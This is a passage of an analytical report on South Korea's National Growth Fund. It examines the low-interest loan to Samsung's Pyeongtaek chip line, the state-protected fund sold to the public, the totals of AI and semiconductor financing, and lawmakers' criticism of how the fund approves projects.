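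류 reported in March that the fund's ordinary rules cap lending and guarantees at 10 trillion won for one company and 2 trillion in one year. Samsung's 2 trillion won loan equals the one-year limit, so the company would need the new exemption for megaprojects only if it wanted more that year. The fund may supply 50 to 60 percent of a project's funding when it lends alongside private institutions, and up to 90 percent when it supports a project alone.

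### What the line will make

The FSC calls the project an "AI semiconductor cluster" and expects it to strengthen Samsung in next-generation HBM and in manufacturing AI chips for other companies. TrendForce's *Samsung to Break Ground on KRW 6T Onyang HBM Fab in Sept* (2026) lists a wider range of products: HBM, other advanced DRAM (the working memory of computers and phones), V-NAND (memory for long-term storage) and foundry chips. The fund's technical criteria do not require a link to AI. According to 류, a memory project can qualify by using a sufficiently advanced manufacturing process, such as 16 nanometres or below for DRAM.

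More HBM and foundry capacity would help the Korean chip designers, but the reported loan terms do not reserve any for them, so they will have to compete with Nvidia and other customers that order far more.

### What the low rate is worth

The state can borrow more cheaply than any company because investors consider its bonds very safe. When the fund lends at about the government bond rate, it passes this advantage on to the borrower. The subsidy is the interest that the borrower saves compared with an ordinary loan:

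yearly subsidy = amount owed × (market rate − loan rate)

Samsung's market rate for this loan is not public, but the government's 2024 plan for semiconductor loans gives a reasonable estimate of the gap. It offered large companies rates 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points below those of general loans, according to The Asia Business Daily's *18 Trillion KRW Financial Package to Boost K-Semiconductor Launches Next Month*. If the fund charges 3 percent and an ordinary lender would charge 4, Samsung saves:

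2 trillion × (0.04 − 0.03) = 20 billion won a year

That is about $14 million. The table shows the saving for other gaps, assuming Samsung receives the 2 trillion won at once and repays it all after five years. The third column shows the single grant today that would be worth the same as five years of savings, discounted at 4 percent a year.

| Gap between market rate and loan rate | Yearly saving (billion won) | Equivalent grant (billion won) | Grant as a share of the first phase |
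|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 16 | 71 | 0.8 percent |
| 1.0 points | 20 | 89 | 1.0 percent |
| 1.5 points | 30 | 134 | 1.5 percent |
| 2.0 points | 40 | 178 | 2.0 percent |

A gap of 2 percentage points between the commercial banks' rate and the fund's is close to the maximum, because the banks are lending to Samsung at less than 4 percent and the fund normally charges at least 2 percent. The banks' rate may also include a discount, but each percentage point on 500 billion won is worth only 5 billion won a year.

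If the fund instead pays out 400 billion won at the start of each year, Samsung owes less at first. With an interest rate gap of one percentage point, it would save 60 billion won over the first five years instead of 100 billion, and another 20 billion won for each year after that until it repaid the loan.

The subsidy is therefore worth less than a tenth of the headline figure of 2.5 trillion won. The cost to taxpayers is also modest. If Samsung repays on time, the state gets back what it borrowed, with interest, and mainly gives up the fee a private lender would have charged for the risk and the work. But the loan uses up part of the state-guaranteed borrowing that the National Assembly allows, and another company might have needed that money more.

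### The loan programme that began in 2024

The method comes from the 17 trillion won semiconductor loan programme that Kim Ki-tae of the FSC helped design. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government announced it in mid-2024, when expectations for the industry were low and many people worried about how competitive Korean chip makers, including Samsung, were. KDB started lending that year and launched the full programme in January 2025, with 4.25 trillion won for the first year. It offered loans of up to 15 years at around 2 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Development Bank Launches 17 Trillion Won Low-Interest Semiconductor Loan*.

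Kim's argument that loans achieve more than grants for the same public spending depends on a bank's ability to lend several times its capital. The government planned to put up to 2 trillion won into KDB, half in cash and half in other assets, to support the 17 trillion won programme. That is about 12 percent of the total, which meets the international minimum of 8 percent for ordinary corporate loans and leaves some room for losses. The government still owns the capital afterwards, whereas it would not get back 2 trillion won given to companies as grants.

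But the companies would have received much more from the grants. Lending 17 trillion won at 0.8 to 1.5 points below the usual rate saves borrowers 136 to 255 billion won a year, so the savings would take roughly eight to fifteen years to reach 2 trillion won. The state's cost is low largely because the borrower gains little from the lower rate, at least when it could have found the money elsewhere.

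For a company that banks would refuse, getting a loan matters more than the rate. The 2024 plan partly reflected this by focusing on chip designers and on small and medium-sized suppliers of materials, parts and equipment, which it offered 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points off the usual rate. The committee approved a loan closer to that purpose on the same day as Samsung's. ISU Specialty Chemicals will receive 100 billion won for ten years, at a rate in the low 3 percent range, to build its battery-materials plant in Ulsan.

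### Would Samsung have built the line anyway?

The case against the loan is that Samsung could easily have paid for the line itself. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won ($80.4 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, almost all of it from chips. At that pace, Samsung earns the loan's 2.5 trillion won in a little over two days and the yearly interest saving of 20 billion won in about 25 minutes. EconoTimes' *Samsung’s Q3 Operating Profit Tops 100 Trillion Won on Chip Demand* (2026) reports that Samsung also announced a cash dividend of 30 trillion won for the quarter, twelve times the loan.

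The committee could not have known in February how large these profits would be, but Samsung's run of record profits had already begun. The third quarter of 2026 was its fourth record in a row, so the run began in the last quarter of 2025. Xinhua's figures imply that Samsung had also earned about 12 trillion won in the third quarter of 2025.

The loan's interest rate could hardly have been decisive even for a poorer company. A discount of one percentage point on 23 percent of the cost lowers the average financing rate for the first phase by less than a quarter of a point, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in memory price forecasts.

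류 quotes someone in the industry who says the biggest obstacles to building a plant are raising equity and the risk of high interest rates, and who praises the new rules for letting a company build with only 10 percent of the capital coming from its own funds. This is a good argument for lending to companies short of cash, but Samsung is paying nearly three quarters of the first phase itself.

### Did the loan speed up construction?

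The FSC's main argument for the loan is that it would let Samsung start operating the line in 2028 instead of around 2030. Starting two years earlier would be a considerable gain while demand for memory exceeds supply.

But Samsung had announced the 2028 date before the loan existed. On 16 November 2025, it said its management committee had decided to build the line's framework and that full operations would begin in 2028, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung to Invest 450 Trillion Won in Korea Over 5 Years*. The Korea Times reported in late January that KDB had "recently" presented the financing plan to Samsung.

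Demand explains the timing better. Samsung postponed the line in 2024 because memory orders were weak, and revised the schedule when AI increased demand for memory, Verdict reports. Samsung also had a political reason to invest at home. It announced the line as part of a 450 trillion won domestic plan soon after South Korea concluded a trade deal with the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung to invest 450 tril. won over next 5 years* (2025).

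The FSC could still be partly right. The government had published its plan for the fund, including the low-interest loans, in September 2025, so Samsung may have expected some support when it chose 2028. But the loan's subsidy, equivalent to a grant of 89 billion won, seems too small to have had a large effect. Suppose the first phase earns 10 percent a year on its 8.8 trillion won and costs 4 percent to finance. Starting two years earlier would then be worth about 1.06 trillion won to Samsung, some twelve times the subsidy. Samsung would not need a subsidy to choose an early start that profitable, and if starting early would lose much money, 89 billion won would be too little to change the decision.

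The new date is not certain either. In August 2026 Samsung was still laying the foundations for the site's two planned buildings, and TrendForce reports that a new chip plant usually takes more than three years from the start of construction to the first shipments. Some work at the site dates from 2022, which may save time. Samsung aims to complete both buildings in 2030, so it will probably operate only part of the plant in 2028.

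### Foreign subsidies and Korean suppliers

Another defence of the loan is that other governments pay chip makers to build plants, so South Korea could lose factories if it offered nothing. That risk is real, but the loan is a weak response to it. In December 2024 the US government awarded Samsung up to $4.7 billion in grants for plants in Texas, on which the company planned to spend about $37 billion. The grants would cover nearly 13 percent of the cost, while the loan covers about 1 percent of the cost of the first phase at Pyeongtaek. South Korea would have to give Samsung about 1.1 trillion won to match the American share in that phase.

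South Korea has other forms of support, notably tax credits for chip investment under the K-Chips Act. Together they may influence where Samsung builds. But Samsung already had other lines operating at Pyeongtaek and a fifth planned, so it had strong reasons to build there without a cheaper loan.

The benefits to suppliers are a better argument for the loan, because smaller companies cannot borrow on Samsung's terms. As part of the deal, Samsung will set up a guarantee programme worth up to 200 billion won with the Korea Credit Guarantee Fund, a state institution that repays banks if a borrower cannot. Samsung will also test Korean suppliers' equipment in each production process. A successful trial could be worth more to a supplier than a cheap loan, since other chip makers are more likely to buy a machine that already works in a Samsung plant.

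These commitments are small compared with the main loan, however, and the state can also help suppliers directly, without lending to their largest customer. On 30 July the fund's committee approved a loan of 50 billion won for Techwing, a company in the HBM supply chain. At the same meeting it approved a loan of 1.3 trillion won to LG Display, another large manufacturer, for a 3 trillion won display investment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Provide 1.3 Trillion Won Low-Interest Loan* (2026). According to GDN Online's *South Korea to launch $35 billion chip fund*, whose headline gives ten times the amount in its text, the government also plans a separate fund of 5 trillion won ($3.52 billion) for chip suppliers and fabless companies and another 5 trillion won in trade finance.

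### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence would be Samsung's investment plans from before and after KDB's offer. If a plan from late 2025 still had the line opening in 2030 without public support, and a later plan moved the date forward because of the loan, that would largely prove the FSC right. The November announcement makes it unlikely that such a plan exists.

The loan contract could also give the fund some assurance about the schedule by requiring Samsung to pay a higher interest rate if it misses the 2028 date. Without such a condition, Samsung can delay the line, as it did in 2024, and keep the low-interest loan.

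Outsiders can compare the fifth line with Samsung's other projects. In August 2026 the company was expanding memory production at Hwaseong and in an existing Pyeongtaek building, and preparing a 6 trillion won HBM plant at Onyang. TrendForce attributes the faster expansion to demand from technology companies and does not mention loans from the fund. If projects without public loans speed up as much as the fifth line, the loan probably made little difference. Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* includes about 2,450 trillion won of planned investment for 2026 to 2040, so there should be many projects to compare.

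The effect on suppliers will be easier to measure. If Korean companies supply a clearly larger share of the equipment for the new line than for the previous one, and the increase is in machines that Samsung first tested under this agreement, the loan will have helped them in a way that they would not have been helped if Samsung had paid for the line from its profits alone.

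## The fund sold to the public

On 22 May 2026, banks and brokers began selling what the FSC calls the National Participation Growth Fund, which lets individuals invest in advanced industries alongside the state. The first offering raised 600 billion won (about $400 million) in five business days. The second, in the autumn, raised 519.8 billion won (about $390 million) of the 600 billion won on offer. Buyers cannot withdraw their money for five years. In return, the state absorbs the first part of any losses and offers a tax deduction.

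### Terms for buyers

The fund was open to anyone aged 19 or over and to wage earners aged 15 or over. The minimum investment was between 100,000 and 1 million won, depending on the seller. The fund is in the highest risk class, so sellers first had to check that it suited the customer.

Asia Economy's *National Participation Growth Fund Worth 600 Billion Won Launches on May 22* gives the main terms. To get the tax relief, people had to invest through a special account, up to 100 million won a year and 200 million won (about $133,000) over five years. Without the relief, the limit was 30 million won a year. The special account was closed to anyone whose interest and dividends had been high enough to incur extra tax in any year from 2023 to 2025.

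Buyers can deduct from their taxable income 40 percent of the first 30 million won they invest, 20 percent of the next 20 million and 10 percent of the 20 million after that, for a maximum deduction of 18 million won. They also pay 9.9 percent tax on the fund's dividends instead of the usual 15.4 percent. Fees are about 1.2 percent a year, or 1 percent for online buyers.

The managers must list the fund on the stock exchange within 90 days, so a buyer who needs cash can sell to another investor. But Oh of Digital Today warns that sellers may not get the price they want. The state can also reclaim the tax relief from anyone who sells within three years.

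### Where the money goes

Mirae Asset, Samsung and KB each manage one of three funds for the public, but all three invest in the same ten sub-funds, so it matters little which one a person buys. Financial News' *Even with a 20% Loss, Principal Is Guaranteed* (2026) lists the sub-funds' sizes in the first offering. DS Asset Management and Mirae Asset each ran a sub-fund of 120 billion won, four other managers had 80 billion each, and the remaining four had 40 billion each. Of the 720 billion total, 600 billion came from the public and 120 billion from the government budget.

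Each sub-fund must put at least 60 percent of its money into 12 advanced industries and related companies. At least 30 percent must be new capital for businesses, including at least 10 percent for unlisted companies and 10 percent for companies that qualified through their technology to list on the Kosdaq, the stock market for younger and smaller firms. Shares on the main Kospi market can count for only 10 percentage points of the 60 percent minimum. Managers can invest the remaining 40 percent as they like.

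The rules set no minimum for AI, so a sub-fund could meet every requirement by investing only in batteries and biotechnology, although newspapers often call the product an AI fund. The limit on Kospi shares also keeps most of the compulsory part out of large chip makers such as Samsung Electronics.

### What the 20 percent covers

Officials say the state absorbs losses of "up to 20 percent". That figure compares the state's 120 billion won with the public's 600 billion. The state's share of the combined 720 billion is 16.7 percent. The sub-fund managers also take first losses on their own stakes of 1 to 5 percent. Together, the state's and managers' money makes up 17.5 to 20.5 percent of each sub-fund, according to Asia Economy's *National Participation Growth Fund Launches on the 22nd*.

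The headline promise that principal is guaranteed even after a 20 percent loss is misleading. In its answers to investors, summarised in Asia Economy's *National Participation Growth Fund Sales Begin on May 22* (2026), the FSC says the fund does not guarantee principal and warns that the actual protection against losses may be below 20 percent.

The protection also works separately in each of the ten sub-funds, as Asia Economy's *Sold Out Immediately After Launch but Lost Principal in Two Months* explains. A sub-fund that has used up its first-loss money cannot draw on what is left in the other nine, even though the managers will combine the ten results into a single return when the fund matures.

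### What a buyer of 10 million won could lose

Suppose somebody invests 10 million won (about $6,600 in May) and the first-loss layer is 17.5 percent of each sub-fund. The buyer's money then belongs to a pool of 12.12 million won, of which 2.12 million absorbs losses first. If all the investments fall by 20 percent:

loss of the pool = 12.12 million × 0.20 ≈ 2.42 million won

loss of the buyer = 2.42 million − 2.12 million ≈ 0.30 million won

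The table's last column shows what happens if the same total loss comes from a few sub-funds that fall by half while the others stay level. All figures are before tax relief and fees.

| Fall in the investments as a whole | Buyer's loss if all sub-funds fall equally (million won) | Buyer's loss if some fall by half and the rest stay level (million won) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0 | 0.79 |
| 20 percent | 0.30 | 1.58 |
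| 40 percent | 2.73 | 3.15 |

With the largest first-loss layer, 20.5 percent, the figures in the middle column would be 0, 0 and 2.45. The protection therefore works well against a moderate fall across all sub-funds, but much less well against a few bad managers. In a crash, the buyer still loses about a quarter of the investment.

The public funds started on 12 June at 1,000 won a unit and had lost as much as 3.9 percent by 31 July. An FSC official said two or three of the ten sub-fund managers had dragged down the average. One of them appears to have been The J Asset Management, which had a return of −20 percent. One of the three funds that The J disclosed had taken in 7.7 billion won and was worth nothing.

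That fund was probably the first-loss layer of The J's sub-fund, because 7.7 billion won is about 19 percent of 40 billion. If so, the layer had lost all its value on paper within two months, and the public would bear any further losses in the sub-fund. If the ten layers had covered losses jointly, buyers would have lost 3.9 percent only if the whole pool had fallen by about 21 percent, which is unlikely if most of the managers were doing reasonably well.

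### Why the second offering sold more slowly

Buyers took 87 percent of the first offering on its first day. The FSC asked its employees not to subscribe, to leave more for the public, according to Asia Economy's *Despite the "Open Run" and Sold-Out Success, Why Did Financial Services Commission*. The government had planned to sell 600 billion won a year for five years. Because demand was strong, it brought the 2027 offering forward to the autumn, Shin (2026) reports in *South Korea to launch second 'People's Growth Fund' worth 600 billion won*.

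| | First offering | Second offering |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | 22 to 29 May | 30 September to 15 October |
| Amount sold (billion won) | 600 of 600 | 519.8 of 600 |
| Initially reserved for people on lower incomes (billion won) | 120 | 300 |
| Kosdaq index on the opening day | 1,161 | 856 |

Demand was weaker in the second sale. Jun (2026), in *State-backed AI fund draws cooler demand in second offering amid loss concerns*, reports that the Kosdaq fell by 31 percent between 22 May and 14 September. The first funds had recovered to about 1,005 won a unit by the end of September, but banks and brokers were reluctant to promote a product that had just lost their customers money. The FSC also barred May buyers from buying again, which excluded many of the keenest customers.

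서울신문's *반도체 ‘피크아웃’ 공포에… 2차 국민성장펀드 ‘완판’ 못 하고 마감* (2026) reports that investors feared the chip boom had peaked and preferred bank deposits while interest rates were high. 박 (2026), in *넉 달 만에 뒤바뀐 흥행 성적표···국민성장펀드 2차 고전한 이유*, cites low returns and the long lock-up. The lock-up alone cannot explain the weak sales, because it was just as long in May, but it deters investors more when they expect prices to fall and deposits pay well.

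The larger reserve for people on lower incomes is not a convincing explanation either. To qualify, a buyer had to earn no more than 50 million won a year in wages, or 38 million in total if they had other income. After five days, sales had reached 330 billion won, including about 111.5 billion to this group, according to 미주헤럴드경제's *2차 국민성장펀드 닷새간 3300억원 팔렸다…목표액 55% 달성* (2026). Everyone else had therefore bought less than 220 billion of the 300 billion open to them.

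During the sale, 146.9 billion won of unsold bank allocations went to brokers, who ended up selling nearly twice as much as the banks. The final total was 86.6 percent of the target, as 안 (2026) reports in *2차 국민참여성장펀드 완판 실패...목표액 86.6% 판매 그쳐*. The weak demand suggests that many people were following recent returns, because the second group of buyers had similar state protection to the first and could invest at much lower share prices. The total was still large for a five-year product after such a fall in the market.

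### The New Deal fund of 2021

The nearest precedent is the National Participation New Deal Fund, which President Moon Jae-in's government sold to individuals in 2021. It was worth 200 billion won and began investing that April, according to Asia Economy's *KDB-Sungjang Finance Announces 2nd Investment Project for 'National Participation New Deal Fund'*. It locked up buyers' money for four years, and the state took the first 21.5 percent of losses. It is unclear how much buyers had earned or lost by the end of that period.

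Park's *Two Years of Managed Fund 'New Deal', Falling More Than KOSPI* reports that six other funds with a New Deal theme lost an average of 30.3 percent between January 2021 and January 2023, compared with 26.9 percent for the Kospi. This loss is frequently cited, but the six appear to have been ordinary funds that asset managers launched around the same policy, without the state's first-loss money.

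Their losses still give an idea of what the protection could have been worth. If the state-backed fund's investments had also fallen by 30.3 percent, its buyers would have lost about 11 percent:

(30.3 − 21.5) ÷ (100 − 21.5) ≈ 11 percent

The real figure could be very different, because the state-backed fund also invested in companies not yet listed and ran two years longer than the period Park covers.

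### Who benefits from the protection

Kwon Dae-young, the FSC's vice chairman, said the fund lets individuals share in the growth of future industries while supplying companies with capital. This argument has some merit, because ordinary savers can rarely buy shares in a company before it lists, and by then professional investors may already have made much of the profit. The state also has a reason to compensate buyers, because it requires the fund's managers to back young companies that a cautious investor might avoid.

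One objection is that taxpayers insure people who have money to spare. In 2020 Sung Tae-yoon, an economist at Yonsei University, criticised the New Deal funds for using taxes to guarantee part of the returns. Asia Economy's *San-eun and Gi-eun Even Pull Money for 'New Deal Fund'* quotes his argument that private investors would probably have financed the projects already if they were profitable.

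The objection is strongest against the tax relief. A person who invests 10 million won can deduct 4 million from taxable income, which saves 600,000 won at a tax rate of 15 percent and 1.4 million at 35 percent. If all the sub-funds fell by 40 percent, the investor taxed at 15 percent would lose 2.13 million won after the tax saving, and the investor taxed at 35 percent would lose 1.33 million. Asia Economy's *Even If I Lose My Investment, the Government Will Cover It* reports that Kang Jin-hyuk, an analyst at Shinhan Investment, expected the fund to be especially popular with people on high taxable incomes for this reason.

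The first-loss money protects every won invested equally, but richer buyers can invest more. A person who invests 100 million won gets ten times as much protection as one who invests 10 million, and a taxpayer with no savings gets none.

To widen access, the government reserved half of the second offering for people on lower incomes. Asia Economy's *National Participation Growth Fund Sells Out, Set to Return in September* (2026) describes this as a way to give them more opportunities to build assets. They bought about 138 billion won, which was 26.5 percent of the amount sold and less than half of the amount reserved for them. In the first offering, which had a much smaller reserve, they had made up about 40 percent of the buyers. *Why young Koreans are less interested in $420 mil. state-backed equity fund* (Lee, 2026) reports that young people had also shown relatively little interest in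 the first offering. Investors must commit their money for five years, so reserving a share does not help people who cannot spare the money for that long.

The protection also leaves less money for the rest of the programme. For the second offering, the FSC took 40 billion won from the state's direct investment budget and 80 billion from its infrastructure budget. The two offerings tie up as much as 240 billion won, nearly a quarter of the 1 trillion the government set aside for first-loss positions in 2026, but they supply less than 4 percent of the money the National Growth Fund planned to invest that year.

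A flat tax credit, worth the same to everyone who invests a given sum, would make the fund fairer without exposing buyers to more risk. A much lower limit on how much of each person's investment the state protects would do the same. The experts 박 cites want better tax benefits and an easier way to sell. Easier selling would help buyers with small savings most, but a larger income deduction would again favour those who pay the highest tax rates.

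## The investments compared: totals, decisions and objections

The table compares the main AI and semiconductor investments, with amounts in billion won. For the three start-ups, the last column shows the company value at which the fund would earn 10 percent a year over five years, assuming new shares make up a fifth of the company after a listing.

| Case | Channel | Fund's own money | Total financing | What the state receives | Who bears the first loss | What would count as success |
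|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions | Direct investment | 250 | 640 | Preferred shares, about 7.4 percent | Ordinary shareholders, then the fund and other preferred shareholders | Repeat orders from customers that own no shares in it; a value of 6.8 trillion won |
| FuriosaAI | Direct investment | 370 | 820 | Shares, about 9.6 percent | Shareholders, including the fund | Sales that keep up with production; a value of 7.7 trillion won |
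| Upstage | Direct investment | 100 | 560 | Shares, about 5.4 percent | Shareholders, including the fund | Paying customers outside government; a value of 3.7 trillion won |
| National AI Computing Centre | Shares in a project company | 18 | 2,500 | Part of the state's 29 percent stake | Shareholders, including the state | Busy chips, lower prices than commercial clouds, more Korean NPUs |
| HMG AI Factory (Hyundai) | Direct investment and low-interest loan | 1,216 | 2,204 | 49 percent of the shares; repayment with interest | Hyundai companies and the fund, as shareholders | Repayment before the GPUs lose their value |
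| Samsung, Pyeongtaek | Low-interest loan | 2,000 | 8,800 | Repayment with interest | Samsung's shareholders | An earlier opening than Samsung would have chosen without the loan |
| Fund sold to the public | Indirect investment | Up to 240, from the state budget | Up to 1,360 | Subordinated stakes | The state and the sub-fund managers | New capital for young companies and a better return than bank deposits |

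The fund's own contributions to the first six cases add up to 3.95 trillion won, or about $3 billion. Samsung and Hyundai's GPU company account for 81 percent of that and the three start-ups for 18 percent. The start-ups are the only cases in which the state could make several times its money. A margin of 0.2 percentage points on the 3 trillion won of loans to Samsung and Hyundai would bring in 6 billion won a year. At that rate, the fund would need 17 years to make up for the loss of its stake in Upstage, the smallest of the three.

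The amount of private money in a deal is a poor measure of what the fund achieved. For every won from the fund, other investors supplied 1.6 won at Rebellions, 1.2 at FuriosaAI and 3.4 in the first phase of Samsung's line at Pyeongtaek. Samsung's ratio is the highest because the company could pay for most of the line itself, which is also the reason to doubt that the loan changed anything.

The cases all involve the foundations of an AI industry, such as chips and models, instead of chatbots or other services, as 유 observes of the three start-ups. The companies also buy from and own shares in each other. Upstage runs its services on FuriosaAI's chips, Samsung owns shares in Rebellions and manufactures its chips, and Samsung SDS leads the national centre and rents out FuriosaAI's cards. These links give the chip designers their first customers, but trouble at one company would also spread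 to others the fund has financed.

### Did AI and semiconductors get their 10 trillion won?

On 1 December the FSC said the fund had provided over 8 trillion won (about $6 billion) in direct investment and financial support to AI-related firms through November. The March target covered AI and semiconductors, so the figures are comparable only if "AI-related" includes chip makers. The regulator did not clarify this in its remarks in The Korea Herald, but adding up the known deals gives a fairly good answer.

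| Recipients | Announced financing (trillion won) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Models, data centres and robots: Upstage, the national centre, Naver, Smilegate, HMG AI Factory, Wonik Robotics | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| AI chip designers: Rebellions, FuriosaAI | 1.05 | 4.88 |
| Samsung's Pyeongtaek line | 2.50 | 7.38 |
| Chip suppliers: Doosan Tesna, Doosan, Techwing | 1.14 | 8.52 |

The FSC's figure very likely includes semiconductors, because the listed deals total more than 8 trillion won only when chip manufacturers and their suppliers are counted. The list is probably incomplete, but without those companies the FSC would have needed another 3 trillion won or more in AI deals that attracted little attention. The figure probably also includes private money, because the fund's own share of the listed deals is only about 6.1 trillion won.

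The 8 trillion won total must also include money that was approved but not yet paid out. The committee approved Hyundai's 2.2 trillion won four days before the end of November, and Samsung's lenders are providing their money over five years, so companies cannot have received close to 8 trillion won.

On this reading, the government had reached about 80 percent of its 10 trillion won target with a month left in the year. At the average pace of the first eleven months, it would end the year at roughly 8.7 trillion won. If the 8 trillion won excluded semiconductors, it would already exceed the 6 trillion won that the 2026 plan set aside for AI.

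The government can still report that it reached 10 trillion won, without any more money going to AI companies, by counting part of the blind funds. These funds total 7.18 trillion won, most of it not yet invested. The plan assigned about a third of the whole programme to AI and semiconductors. If the FSC credited a third of the blind funds to these sectors, that would add 2.4 trillion won to the 8 trillion and bring the total above 10 trillion, assuming the 8 trillion does not already include some of that money.

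### Three totals for the whole programme

By the end of October the fund had approved 22.3 trillion won, according to 헤럴드경제. The table compares this with the 2026 plan. Its third column adds the five projects the committee approved on 26 November, using the amounts in 도's report.

| Channel (trillion won) | Plan for 2026 | Approved by end of October | With the five November projects | Share of plan |
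|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct investment | 3.0 | 2.83 | 3.67 | 122 percent |
| Indirect investment | 7.0 | 3.93 | 4.03 | 58 percent |
| Infrastructure | 10.0 | 8.31 | 8.31 | 83 percent |
| Low-interest loans | 10.0 | 7.22 | 10.61 | 106 percent |
| *Total* | *30.0* | *22.3* | *26.6* | *89 percent* |

Direct investment has passed its target, which is good news for those who wanted more share purchases and fewer loans. The result looks slightly better than it is because the November figure includes the 225 billion won that Hyundai's companies are putting into their own project.

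The official total after the November meeting was 28.3 trillion won, or 94.3 percent of the year's target, about 1.7 trillion won more than this sum. The difference may be because the official figure includes the policy funds and the budget money in the fund sold to the public. The committee could also have approved something else earlier in November.

박 reports that by 2 December the total had risen above 32 trillion won (about $24 billion) because it now included investment funds that managers had just finished raising. The increase of about 4 trillion won is little more than half of what these blind funds raised, so the earlier total presumably already included the rest.

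All three totals are correct by their own rules, but they count different things. The approved investments include both a loan to Samsung, which has a building site, and a blind fund that has made no investments yet and has only promises from its investors.

Han Chang-min, a lawmaker from the small Social Democratic Party, found even more generous counting at KDB. The bank reported all its outstanding loans, 277.6 trillion won, as "productive finance", the government's term for lending that supports business and innovation. The state-owned Industrial Bank of Korea put only about 11 percent of its loans in that category.

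### Plans for 2027

The government plans to supply 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) through the fund in 2027 and wants to add aerospace and quantum technology to the eligible industries. The FSC is asking ministries and local governments what they need before it draws up the detailed plan. Son Young-chae, who heads the regulator's National Growth Fund task force, urged them to submit as many promising projects as they could.

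The FSC also promised over 10 trillion won for AI-related sectors in 2027. That figure is higher than the 8 trillion won of 2026, but about the same as the original 2026 target if "AI-related" again includes semiconductors. The sectors' share of the programme would then fall from 34 percent in the 2026 plan to about 25 percent. The final amount could be higher, and a smaller share of a larger fund need not hurt the chip designers. Still, the government is not planning to increase AI spending in line with the fund's one-third expansion.

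The fund may have more trouble finding good projects than finding money. 이데일리 describes finding suitable investments and earning adequate returns as urgent concerns for 2027. A yearly target makes the problem worse, because officials who are behind in October have a reason to approve large, easy loans in November. There is no proof that this happened in 2026, but loans made up 3.4 trillion of the 4.3 trillion won approved at the November meeting.

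### How a proposal reaches the committee

The National Assembly examined the fund's decisions in October, during its annual audit of the government. *200조로 덩치 키우는 국민성장펀드…심의·쏠림·손실보전 '논란'* (김, 2026) reports that the government had recently decided to enlarge the fund to 200 trillion won, and that lawmakers on the National Policy Committee, which oversees the FSC, criticized the fund's reviews, choice of recipients and protection against losses.

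According to *국민성장펀드 투자심의 공정성 논란* (박, 2026), the hearing on 8 October showed that the fund management committee, which makes the final decisions, had approved all 30 proposals it had considered. Park Jun-tae of the conservative People Power Party, the main opposition, said the committee had in effect ratified decisions made elsewhere.

Kim Hyung-yeon of the Rebuilding Korea Party, a smaller liberal party, supplied figures for the earlier stages. 뉴스토마토's *정무위, 정책자금 배분·부실 관리 도마* (2026) reports that KDB was handling 268 cases but had received formal applications for only 45. The fund had refused support in 122 cases, 115 of them before the company applied. No proposal that passed the preliminary screening had failed later.

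A company therefore faces its hardest test during KDB's preliminary screening, before the two expert committees see its proposal.

### What a 100 percent approval rate shows

Thirty approvals in a row are strong evidence that the final committee rarely refuses anything. If it rejected proposals independently with a probability of 10 percent, the chance of 30 approvals would be:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 percent

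With a rejection rate of 5 percent, the chance would be 21 percent. So the committee's true rate is probably below 10 percent, but it could be above zero.

This does not show that the fund accepts every project. Comparing the 30 approvals with the 122 refusals gives an approval rate of about 20 percent:

30 ÷ (30 + 122) ≈ 20 percent

The comparison is rough because the figures came from two lawmakers and may refer to different dates. Some of the 122 companies may have been obviously ineligible. Even so, the fund clearly turns many applicants away. A bank's loan committee can likewise approve almost everything it sees if staff have already screened out the weak cases.

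The figures are therefore more consistent with earlier screening than with no screening. But they don't answer Park Jun-tae's objection, which now applies to the preliminary screening. The fund has not published the criteria for this stage, which decides nearly every case, and there is little record of why a company failed if it never filed an application. Outsiders cannot tell whether KDB rejected 115 projects because they were bad or because they did not look like the ones it usually finances. The second possibility is a concern because the FSC itself has acknowledged that KDB looks more at finances than at technology.

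Kim complained that companies recommended by the FSC's new joint body of investors and ministries won approval quickly, while 66 projects submitted through the ordinary route had been waiting for almost a year. A fast route makes sense if specialists have already examined the technology, but it is unfair if the recommendation mainly reflects whom a company knows. Without published criteria, it is hard to tell which is the case.

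There is some evidence that proposals are debated before they reach the final committee. Members of the investment review committee objected to the investments in Upstage and FuriosaAI. Lee Eog-weon replied that these were individual members' views, not the committee's, according to 이투데이's *국민성장펀드 심사ㆍ특혜 의혹 도마* (2026). Song Eon-seog, also of the People Power Party, demanded documents showing how officials had considered and resolved the objections. Those documents would be the best evidence of what the committees contribute. If objections led to a smaller investment, a lower share price or stricter conditions, the reviews matter even when every proposal is approved.

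### Ties to recipients and claims of favouritism

Lawmakers also said some members of the fund management committee had direct ties to companies the fund financed. The rules bar members from reviewing proposals in which they have an interest. Park Jun-tae pointed out that excluded members could still attend the lunches and dinners around the meetings and influence colleagues there.

Lee said the fund had review procedures and safeguards against conflicts of interest, and promised to take more care over how the money was managed. This is a weak answer to a specific complaint. At almost no cost, the FSC could publish which members stepped aside from each decision and keep those members away from the meals. Some ties are unavoidable because few people in South Korea understand AI chips and have never worked with a Korean chip company. Excluding everyone with ties would leave the committee without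 expertise, which is a reason to disclose them instead.

Park Jun-tae alleged favouritism towards FuriosaAI because the government had agreed to invest 370 billion won before all the private money was certain. Lee answered that most of it was in place. Korean investors had shown strong interest before the decision but supplied less than that interest suggested, which partly supports both positions. A state fund sometimes has to commit first to attract private investors, so doing so does not prove favouritism. The fund could protect itself by making its payment conditional on a minimum amount of private money.

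The Upstage dispute continued in November. Pressian's *野, 하정우-업스테이지 특혜 의혹 제기* (2026) reports that opposition lawmaker Cho Bae-sook again brought up former presidential secretary Ha Jung-woo's advisory work for Upstage and his 10,000 shares in the company. The government denied that Ha had any influence, and the science ministry said that experts had evaluated the candidates. That reply concerns the ministry's own selection of Upstage and does not explain how the fund dealt with the objections inside its review committee.

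### Large companies and the capital region

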